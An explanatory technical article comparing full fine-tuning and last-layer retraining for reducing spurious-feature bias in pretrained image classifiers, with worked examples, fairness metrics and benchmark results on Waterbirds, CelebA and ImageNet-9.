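# Full fine-tuning versus last-layer retraining for debiasing pretrained image models

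## The two methods, the images they need and how results are measured

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as waterbird and landbird, or melanoma and benign mole. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A network can be accurate on average but make many more mistakes on one group of images than on another, often because it relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data, such as the water behind a duck. Debiasing means changing the network to reduce the difference in error rates while keeping its classifications useful.

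Developers often cannot retrain a model from scratch, because the original training images may be confidential, as hospital scans usually are, or the training run may be too expensive to repeat. They do have the pretrained model and sometimes a smaller set of labelled images. They can use these images to update every weight in the network, which is full fine-tuning, or to fit a new final layer while keeping the other weights fixed, which is last-layer retraining.

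### How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong feature

A pretrained classifier consists of a feature extractor E, meaning every layer except the last, and the last layer itself. The extractor turns an image x into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = w · E(x) + b

With two classes, a score above zero means the positive class, and a fixed function converts the score into a probability. The last layer is far smaller than the extractor. In ResNet-50, which many debiasing experiments use, the extractor has about 23.5 million weights and outputs 2,048 features, so a last layer of this form has only 2,049 numbers to fit.

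Standard training adjusts both parts together to minimise the average loss over all n training images, (1/n) Σ ℓ(score(xᵢ), yᵢ). The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The formula does not include groups. In the Waterbirds benchmark, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a model that used only the background would be right on 95% of them, and the other 5% would have little weight in the average.

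Networks also tend to learn easy features first, which is known as simplicity bias. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature whenever βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c. Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) acknowledges that it is less clear what makes a feature easy in a natural photograph.

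The network may still have learned the core feature. In the experiments of *Complexity Matters* (2024), easier spurious features slowed the learning of core features, and networks kept representing the spurious feature even after learning the core one well. The extractor then outputs both features, and the error comes from how the last layer weights them. In a worse case, derived in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), a network never learns the core feature of the majority groups because, within a class, the spurious feature has a lower noise-to-signal ratio than the core feature.

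### A small example

Let the core feature c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the spurious feature s be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The extractor outputs c and s as separate numbers, and after training, the last layer gives c a weight of 1 and s a weight of 2.

| Group | c | s | Old score, c + 2s | Old answer | New score, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +3 | right | +1 |
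| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1 | wrong | +1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | +1 | wrong | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | right | −1 |

The old last layer is wrong whenever c and s disagree. If they agree in 95% of images, it scores 95% overall and 0% on two of the four groups. Changing the weights to 1 for c and 0 for s corrects every error without changing the extractor. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group moves the weights towards these values, because s then carries no information about the label.

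Now suppose that the extractor outputs only the sum, u = c + 2s. The values −3, −1, +1 and +3 then belong to a landbird, a waterbird, a landbird and a waterbird, respectively. A last layer can compute only a·u + b, so it must choose one cut point and label everything on one side a waterbird. Because the classes alternate, no cut point separates them. The best one gets three groups right and the fourth entirely wrong, however many balanced images the developer collects. Correcting this requires changing the extractor, which full fine-tuning can do, for instance until it outputs c alone. Whether it does so depends on the new images, because minimising the average loss will favour s again if s agrees with c in most of them too.

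Real networks have thousands of features, most of them partly mixed, and the core signal is noisy, so a spurious feature may improve average accuracy even when the core feature is present. Xue, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *BMFT*, traced bias to both mixed features in the extractor and wrong weights in the last layer. They argued that retraining the last layer from scratch works only if the extractor has captured the core features well and separated them from the biased ones.

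### Full fine-tuning, step by step

Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new images. The developer feeds the network a batch, computes the loss and its gradient, and slightly adjusts all the weights in every layer.

The simplest loss is again cross-entropy. Where one class is rare, as disease usually is, developers often weight it. Xue and colleagues multiplied the loss on each positive image by Nₙ/(Nₙ + Nₚ) and on each negative image by Nₚ/(Nₙ + Nₚ), where Nₚ and Nₙ count the positive and negative images, so that the rarer class counted for more. To this they added a fairness penalty B:

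L = L_classification + βB

B = |p̄(positives, group 0) − p̄(positives, group 1)| + |p̄(negatives, group 0) − p̄(negatives, group 1)|

Here p̄ is the average probability that the model assigns to the positive class across the images in question. The penalty uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers because gradient methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. The number β sets how much classification loss the developer will accept for a smaller difference. Xue and colleagues chose 0.02 for ResNet-50.

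Plain full fine-tuning needs only class labels. Balancing the groups or adding the penalty also requires a group label for every new image. All these versions are called full fine-tuning, so it helps to check which one a study ran. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one version with balanced images, one with a penalty and one with both.

Full fine-tuning takes a moderate amount of computing. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the skin model for 20 epochs (passes over the images), compared with 200 for the original training, and the chest X-ray model for 10, compared with 100. They also used at most a quarter as many images. Overfitting is the more serious problem, because the method adjusts millions of weights using perhaps a few thousand images. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments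 by Cherepanova and colleagues in which fully trained networks satisfied a fairness penalty on the training images but were less fair than the untreated model on test images. Applying the penalty to a held-out set and fine-tuning the whole network on that set did not solve the problem.

### Last-layer retraining, step by step

The standard recipe comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, who called it deep feature reweighting. The developer runs each new image through the frozen extractor once and stores the features, discards the old last layer, and fits another from scratch by logistic regression. With labels y of +1 or −1 and m images, the fit minimises

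(1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · E(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The second sum drives the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, which matters when there are nearly as many features as images, or more. Its strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Once they had stored the features, fitting took only minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images.

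Mao and colleagues kept the frozen extractor and the balanced images but added a fairness penalty to the loss. They reasoned that a single linear layer has far less capacity than a whole network to satisfy the penalty by memorising individual images.

The balanced recipe needs a group label for each image used in the refit but none for the original training images. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) use "last-layer retraining" more broadly, for any refit of the last layer on held-out images, balanced or not. They say the method gives much of the benefit of full fine-tuning with a fraction of the computation, provided the extractor has already learned both core and spurious features from standard training.

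### The images: balance and resemblance

The labelled images used for either method form the external dataset. It must include images in which the spurious feature and the label disagree, since otherwise it contains no evidence that the feature is spurious. When Hill and colleagues varied the group proportions in both stages of training, last-layer retraining gave significant gains over standard training only when the held-out images were better balanced across groups than the original training images.

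Studies balance their datasets in different ways. For example, an external dataset might have 1,000 images of light skin, including 100 melanomas, and 200 images of dark skin, including 10 melanomas. Kirichenko and colleagues would keep every image in the smallest combination of label and attribute and cut the other three combinations to the same size, leaving 10 images in each and 40 in all. Xue and colleagues would equalise the number of images per attribute and the ratio of positive to negative labels within each, leaving 200 images of each skin tone, 10 of them melanomas, and 400 images in all. Both rules remove the link between skin tone and diagnosis. The second keeps ten times as many images, but melanoma remains rare among them. A developer who wants to keep every image can instead sample small groups more often or give them more weight in the loss.

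There are therefore three datasets: the original training data, the external data and the test data. The external data is kept separate from the training data because a penalty computed on the training images has almost no error to act on. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) splits each group's error into label noise, systematic misfit and variance, which is the extra error on unseen images. Large image networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so noise and misfit nearly vanish on those images, and the difference between groups A and B on new images is almost entirely |V_A − V_B|, the difference in variance. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise got much better results from retraining the last layer on held-out images than on reused training images.

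The external data may also differ from the test data, and group balancing changes only the group proportions. A balanced set from one clinic still has that clinic's cameras, lighting and mix of diseases. Xue and colleagues argued that full fine-tuning shifts a model towards the external dataset, so the test images need to resemble that dataset. Their argument is relevant to melanoma classifiers that are debiased on one image collection and used on another.

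### Measuring the result

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the model's answer (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and A for the sensitive attribute.

**Worst-group accuracy** is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, min_g P(Ŷ = Y | group g). Each group is usually one combination of attribute and class, as in the bird example.

**AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as one half. It doesn't require a score cut-off between positive and negative predictions. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

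**The equalised-odds gap** builds on a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Within each group, the true-positive rate (TPR) is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) and the false-positive rate (FPR) is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Zietlow and colleagues calculate the gap between two groups as |TPR₀ − TPR₁| + |FPR₀ − FPR₁|.

**Statistical parity difference** is |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|. Hardt and colleagues objected to it because it does not take the true label into account. If 10% of one group and 5% of another have a disease, a perfect classifier has a statistical parity difference of 0.05 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.

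The invented figures below show how these measures can pull apart. Each skin-tone group has 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients.

| Model | TPR light / dark | FPR light / dark | Equalised-odds gap | Statistical parity difference | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.70 |
| Dark-skin group improved | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.85 |
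| Light-skin group made worse | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Both groups made worse | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| "Healthy" for everyone | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The only model that helps anyone ranks below three others if models are judged by the equalised-odds gap alone. The model in the last row is the extreme case. It gives every image the same answer, so it treats the groups identically but finds no disease, and its AUC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

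Levelling down means narrowing a difference between groups by making predictions worse for the better-served group, or for everyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary lung-cancer screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients. Its developers can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much, even though a difference between the groups remains. The developers can still remove it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this helps no Black patient and leaves some white patients' cancers undetected. Requiring equality doesn't specify how well the system must perform for each group, and a developer who wants equality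 with the least loss of overall accuracy will often do best by changing uncertain predictions in both groups.

Zietlow and colleagues found that many fairness methods for image networks lowered accuracy for every group, including the one that already fared worst. They recommended reporting the accuracy of the worst-performing group, but warned against using its true-positive rate alone, because a model can reach a rate of 1 by labelling every image positive. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. If a cancer affects 1% of patients of each skin tone, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate for each skin tone. Its worst-group accuracy drops to 0 only when the groups also separate sick patients from healthy ones.

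## Birds and celebrity faces: retraining the last layer on balanced images

The best-known tests of last-layer retraining use two public datasets, one of birds and one of celebrity faces. Researchers still use both as benchmarks, including in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). The second paper also uses deep feature reweighting as a baseline.

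### The two datasets

Waterbirds is a composite. Its makers took bird photographs from one collection and set each bird against a land or water scene from another. CelebA contains real photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 attributes. The task used here is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender, as the dataset labels it. Hill and colleagues give these group sizes:

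| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four training sizes for Waterbirds but assign them to the wrong groups, so waterbirds on water appear to be the largest group. Hill and colleagues' version is consistent across the dataset, with landbirds making up a little over three-quarters of the images in all three parts. The mislabeling does not change any result, because worst-group accuracy does not depend on the groups' names.

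The validation images serve as the external dataset. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so bird type and background are not linked. The CelebA validation set, however, has nearly the same proportions as the training set, and blond men make up less than 1% of each.

Gender is also a weaker clue to hair colour than the background is to the bird. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so a model given only a person's gender would be most accurate by always predicting "not blond". Gender matters when hair colour is unclear, because a model that relies on it will usually classify a man as not blond.

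### Deep feature reweighting with real numbers

Kirichenko and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet, a general collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. They trained it in the standard way on Waterbirds for 100 epochs, or on CelebA for 50, which produced the biased model. They then refitted its last layer on the validation images, as described earlier.

Each balanced subset contained 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA. They rescaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the effect of the penalty on large weights would not depend on the feature's original scale. They tried seven penalty strengths, fitting on half the validation images, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on balanced subsets of the whole validation set.

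Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% with it.

Averaging the weights of the ten fits gives the same scores as averaging the outputs of ten models, because the score is linear in the weights, but it requires storing only one last layer. Averaging helps most on CelebA, where each subset contains only 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women. A single fit reached about 85% there, and an average of three reached 88.6%.

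The table compares the results with those of group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
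| Last layer refitted on balanced validation images | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced training images | 90.2 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 90.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

Retraining about 2,049 parameters therefore worked about as well as training the whole network with far more group labels. It also worked when the starting model was much worse. Under one choice of training settings, a Waterbirds model had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and retraining its last layer raised that to 88.0%.

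Kirichenko and colleagues calculated mean accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of birds appear against the matching background, so the background is useful evidence when accuracy is measured this way. By this measure, a model that relies less on such correlations makes three times as many errors on Waterbirds (5.8% compared with 1.9%) and nearly twice as many on CelebA (8.7% compared with 4.7%).

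The benefit of retraining appears when the mix of groups changes. Accuracy on any mix of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Retraining raised the lowest group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. A developer who was sure the mix would never change and cared only about total errors would have no reason to retrain.

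Small differences between methods on CelebA mean little. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, one percentage point of worst-group accuracy is fewer than two photographs. At 88% accuracy, the standard error from sampling test images is about 2.4 points. The rise from 46.9% to 88.3% is far too large to be due to chance, but the 0.6-point gap between deep feature reweighting and Group DRO could easily be due to chance.

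### What the extractor had already learned

If retraining only the last layer is enough, the extractor must already represent the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. They trained several networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, and measured worst-group accuracy (in percent) without retraining the last layer.

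| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds misclassified most of its worst group on ordinary images. On images with a grey background, it was almost as good as a network trained only on such images. It could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions when the two conflicted.

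The network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests an explanation similar to the earlier example, in which the extractor output the two features separately. The effect also appeared when the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% with the bird removed.

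Mao and colleagues ran a similar test on CelebA with a smaller network, ResNet-18. They cut out the hair, placed it on a grey background, refitted the last layer on 428 of these images and tested it on the remaining 28,872. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3% for an extractor trained on the original, unbalanced data and 82.7% for one trained on balanced data. However, the hair came from CelebA's training photographs, so the first extractor's training data probably included most of these people.

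Much of the Waterbirds network's ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. When they refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network without first training it on Waterbirds, they got 88.7%. Waterbirds has fewer than 4,800 training images, which is very few for learning to recognise birds from scratch.

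CelebA is better evidence that standard training on biased data teaches the core feature. A network trained on it from random weights improved from 39.8% to 85.0% after last-layer retraining, while the plain ImageNet network reached only 73.1%.

The extractor gets worse as the spurious correlation approaches 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training a small network from random weights on coloured handwritten digits, where each of five classes has its own colour. Without any correlation, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

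| Share of images with the class's usual colour | Standard training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

At 95%, the refit recovers nearly everything the network lost. At 100%, it recovers much less, because colour alone was enough to fit the training data and learning the digit as well gave no further benefit. The refit recovers even less when the core feature is harder to learn. In one set of images, a handwritten 0 or 1 sat above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle. Refitting then worked about as well as it did on an extractor trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4% on a two-way choice.

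### Retraining more than the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained larger parts of the network on the balanced validation images. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block of layers | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |

In each row, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the chosen layers from scratch, so the poor result in the bottom row is not evidence against full fine-tuning. The "all layers" network started with random weights and had to learn everything from a few hundred images of birds or faces, whereas full fine-tuning would have started with the learned weights and adjusted them. The last-block row has a milder form of the same problem. Retraining more layers gives the method more weights to fit, but here it also discards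 more of what the network had learned, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

In a separate baseline that comes closer, they fine-tuned the full network from ImageNet weights on the balanced validation images for ten epochs, reaching 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. This is worse than deep feature reweighting, but the comparison is uneven because this network was never trained on the much larger Waterbirds or CelebA training sets.

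Their other figures allow a fairer comparison, with both methods starting from the same ImageNet network. Refitting only the last layer, on balanced images from the same validation sets, gave 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. Full fine-tuning was therefore about equal on birds and 11 points better on hair colour. This is probably because ImageNet features already distinguish kinds of bird but are less suited to hair colour, so the extractor had much left to learn only on CelebA.

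These experiments show that retraining the last layer is enough when the extractor already has good features. None of them fine-tunes every layer of the biased model on the balanced images, so they do not show that full fine-tuning would do worse.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the extractor before refitting the last layer. It splits the training images into two halves by how closely each image's features match the average for its class, and penalises differences in loss between the halves. After refitting the last layer on group-balanced validation data, it reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, 0.2 and 1.0 points above deep feature reweighting.

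In a matched comparison, they also tested two ways of making the split. Before the refit, worst-group accuracy was 69.0% with one and 78.9% with the other; afterwards, it was 90.6% and 90.3%. The refit removed the roughly ten-point gap, which suggests that the gap came mostly from the last layer. The result also means that a model's worst-group accuracy before the refit poorly predicts its accuracy afterwards.

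### Why the new images must be better balanced

Deep feature reweighting uses images that the extractor has not seen and balances them. Both changes seem to matter.

Kirichenko and colleagues argued that reusing training images for the refit gives worse results because the network has already fitted the few blond men in the training set, so their features no longer resemble those of blond men outside it. To check this, they removed the minority groups from the first stage of training and used them only in the refit. With no blond men in the first stage, the CelebA model's worst-group accuracy was 21.7% before the refit and 89.0% after it, higher than when the first stage included blond men.

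This raised the possibility that new images help even without balancing. According to Hill and colleagues, LaBonte and colleagues found in 2023 that refitting on held-out images with the same imbalance as the training set still improved worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch", and Hill and colleagues set out to explain it.

Their initial hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class tend to converge on the class average late in training. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so their average would mostly describe waterbirds on water, and a last layer fitted to such averages would be biased. Features of new images do not collapse, so the groups would still be spread out when the last layer is refitted on them. Gradient descent might then find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which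 can in some settings be the fairest one.

They measured collapse with

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how features vary within a class, Σ_B describes how the class averages differ, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. Full collapse means that NC₁ goes to zero. It did not do so on either image dataset, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out images stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

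The results didn't support the second half of the hypothesis either. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer was still some distance from the widest-margin boundary. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds and around 0.5 on CelebA.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority images separately for the two stages, using five values from 0.05 to 1 and keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the standard network on all the data in a single round, while the two-stage method used 80% for the first stage and the held-out 20% for the refit. The refit helped much only when its images were better balanced, and it did harm when they were less balanced. A refit at a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as standard training at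 that ratio. The pattern was the same with a Swin transformer, a different kind of network.

Another comparison used the benchmarks' ordinary group proportions, without balancing the classes. Refitting the last layer on held-out images with the training set's group ratio either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of standard training.

On this account, the earlier Waterbirds experiments got their seemingly free improvement from the validation set, in which backgrounds are already balanced within each class. Automatic feature reweighting, another method, refits the last layer without group labels. It weights each held-out image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. A biased model's errors are mostly on images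 from minority groups, so the weights balance the groups indirectly.

### Balancing by discarding images or by weighting them

Developers often lack group labels, so they balance the classes instead. This can help because the smallest group in each dataset belongs to the rarer class. Cutting the CelebA training set to equal numbers of blond and non-blond people raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

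Class balancing can also fail when it is used to train the whole network. Hill and colleagues summarise what *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found about three balancing methods: discarding images from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss. Discarding images substantially lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while extra sampling and extra weight did so on CelebA.

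Equalising the classes fails on Waterbirds because it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training, from one epoch to the next. Hill and colleagues attribute this to how the whole network learns, not to the class proportions. They saw similar collapses on CelebA when they balanced the groups by sampling the smaller ones more often or giving them more weight.

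The last layer was much less fragile. A CelebA network trained with extra weight on the blond class had very poor worst-group accuracy, but refitting its last layer with balanced classes raised that accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's, so its feature extractor was evidently still usable.

How the images are balanced matters even when retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% on CelebA by discarding images until the groups were equal, and 67.7% by keeping all the images and sampling the small groups more often. The second result also used a different fitting procedure, so balancing may not explain the whole gap. But Hill and colleagues also found that discarding images worked best for group-balanced refits on CelebA.

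Discarding images is wasteful, however, and Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, argue that weighting can do better if the weights are right. The usual choice is to weight the rare class by π₋/π₊, the ratio of the common class's share to the rare class's share. They showed that this is correct only when images are plentiful compared with features. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of images. For two bell-shaped clusters of features and a squared-error loss, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate simplifies to

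ρ = (2π₋ − δ) / (2π₊ − δ), provided that δ < 2π₊

If the rare class makes up 20% of the images, the usual weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With one feature for every five images, δ is 0.2 and the formula gives 1.4/0.2 = 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, no weight can equalise the errors. Discarding images worsens the shortage by raising δ to δ/(2π₊), here from 0.2 to 0.5. In the model, the best weighting therefore had lower error than discarding, and the advantage grew as images became scarcer.

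They tested the formula on CelebA by refitting the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair, which 21% of the images show. They counted only the three directions that accounted for 99% of the variation, because most of the features carried almost no information. With 20 images, the formula gave a weight of about 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8, and the larger weight led to a much lower error on the worse class. With 1,000 images, the two weights were nearly identical, and neither was the best in practice.

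This experiment involved a rare class rather than a spurious feature, so it does not refute the argument for discarding images to break a link between gender and hair colour. It does show that weighting may perform poorly because of the weight chosen.

### Adding a fairness penalty

Mao and colleagues asked whether a penalty in the loss could reduce the difference between groups further than balancing alone. Their penalty compares men and women on two quantities, the probability wrongly given to "blond" for people who are not blond and the probability wrongly withheld from people who are. They measured the equalised-odds gap as the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, where Zietlow and colleagues add the two. The CelebA results are averages over 20 runs:

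| What they trained | Images | Gap on the images used for fitting | Gap on test images | Weighted accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network with penalty | Original training set | 0.000 | 0.499 | 91.4% |
| Last layer | Unbalanced validation set | 0.308 | 0.327 | 91.3% |
| Last layer | Balanced set | 0.100 | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Last layer with penalty | Unbalanced validation set | 0.177 | 0.153 | 90.1% |
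| Last layer with penalty | Balanced set | 0.031 | 0.107 | 89.2% |

The fully fine-tuned network satisfied the penalty perfectly on its training images but had by far the largest gap on new ones, a clear case of overfitting. This is not a fair comparison between full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining, because the whole network was trained on the original, unbalanced images and the best last layer on a balanced set. The comparisons among the last-layer rows are more informative. On the balanced set, adding the penalty roughly halved the test gap, from 0.207 to 0.107, and lowered weighted accuracy by 1.6 points.

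One weakness of the balanced set was that the extractor had already trained on many of its images. The set contained 1,569 images per group, which is every image of a blond man in the training and validation sets, and 1,387 of those came from the training set. This overlap may explain why the gap roughly doubled or more between the fitting images and the test images in both balanced rows, but hardly grew, or even shrank, in the rows that used only validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that a balanced set of images new to the extractor would have done better, though it would have been much smaller.

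The gap could also shrink because the better-served group does worse, and the table does not rule that out. Mao and colleagues ran another version that minimised the loss of whichever group had the highest loss. In this version, at least, worst-group accuracy on the test images rose from 39.3% for the whole network to 73.2% for a plain refit on balanced images and 80.3% for a balanced refit with the new loss.

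One of Mao and colleagues' results seems to conflict with Hill and colleagues' conclusion. Refitting the original network's last layer on the unbalanced validation set raised worst-group accuracy from 26.8% to 59.8%. Class weights may explain the increase. Mao and colleagues used a weighted cross-entropy in their penalised losses, and if they also used it in the plain refit, it would have favoured the rare blond class, including blond men.

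The fully fine-tuned network did less badly on UTKFace, another set of face photographs. The task was to tell people over 35 from younger ones, and gender was again the sensitive attribute. The network's test gap was 0.141, slightly smaller than the 0.152 from refitting the last layer on unbalanced images. Refitting the last layer on balanced images with a penalty reduced the gap to 0.026, while weighted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.1%. The smallest group makes up 13% of the training images in UTKFace, compared with less than 1% in CelebA, so the fully fine-tuned network had many more examples of its rarest group to learn from.

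## ImageNet backgrounds and textures: retraining the last layer on altered images

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the retraining images came from the same source as the test images and differed mainly in how often each group appeared. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layers of ordinary ImageNet classifiers on images that a deployed model would rarely be given, such as animals pasted onto the wrong scenery and photographs redone in the style of a random artwork. They then tested the classifiers on both altered and unaltered images.

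### The background test sets

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measures how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, contains ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, including dog, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects with a segmentation program and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues added a version with paintings as the backgrounds.

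| Test set | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out | From an image of a random class |
| Foreground-only | Cut out | Black |
| Painting-background | Cut out | A random painting |

Backgrounds in ordinary photographs help predict the object's class. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on images without the object, and these networks still classified 40–50% of the original test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the original images, a network trained on originals needed the background, since it classified the full image correctly but misclassified the same object in Mixed-Rand.

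Pasting an object onto a new background itself causes errors. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so most of the drop had already occurred on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured reliance on backgrounds by the gap between the two mixed sets, which was 6.0 points for this network.

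### What the new last layer gained

An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, so even the baseline needed a new last layer for ImageNet-9. Kirichenko and colleagues trained this layer on the 45,000 original training images, using the frozen features of a ResNet-50. They trained a second layer on Mixed-Rand training images and a third on equal numbers of Mixed-Rand and original images.

The baseline scored 92% on foreground-only images and 86% on Mixed-Rand, which suggests that the extractor already represented the objects well. Retraining with Mixed-Rand images significantly improved accuracy on Mixed-Rand, foreground-only and painting-background images, although the new training data contained no black backgrounds or paintings. The gain was small on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and appeared only when retraining used all 45,000 images. Kirichenko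 and colleagues argue that this is because ImageNet-R differs from ordinary photographs mainly in ways other than the background.

They also replaced the background of each test image with seven alternatives and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Separately, they counted how often the prediction on a Mixed-Rand image matched the class of the background.

| Images used to fit the last layer | Prediction unchanged by a new background | Prediction matches the background's class |
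|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 14.8% |
| Mixed-Rand | 92.4% | 11.2% |
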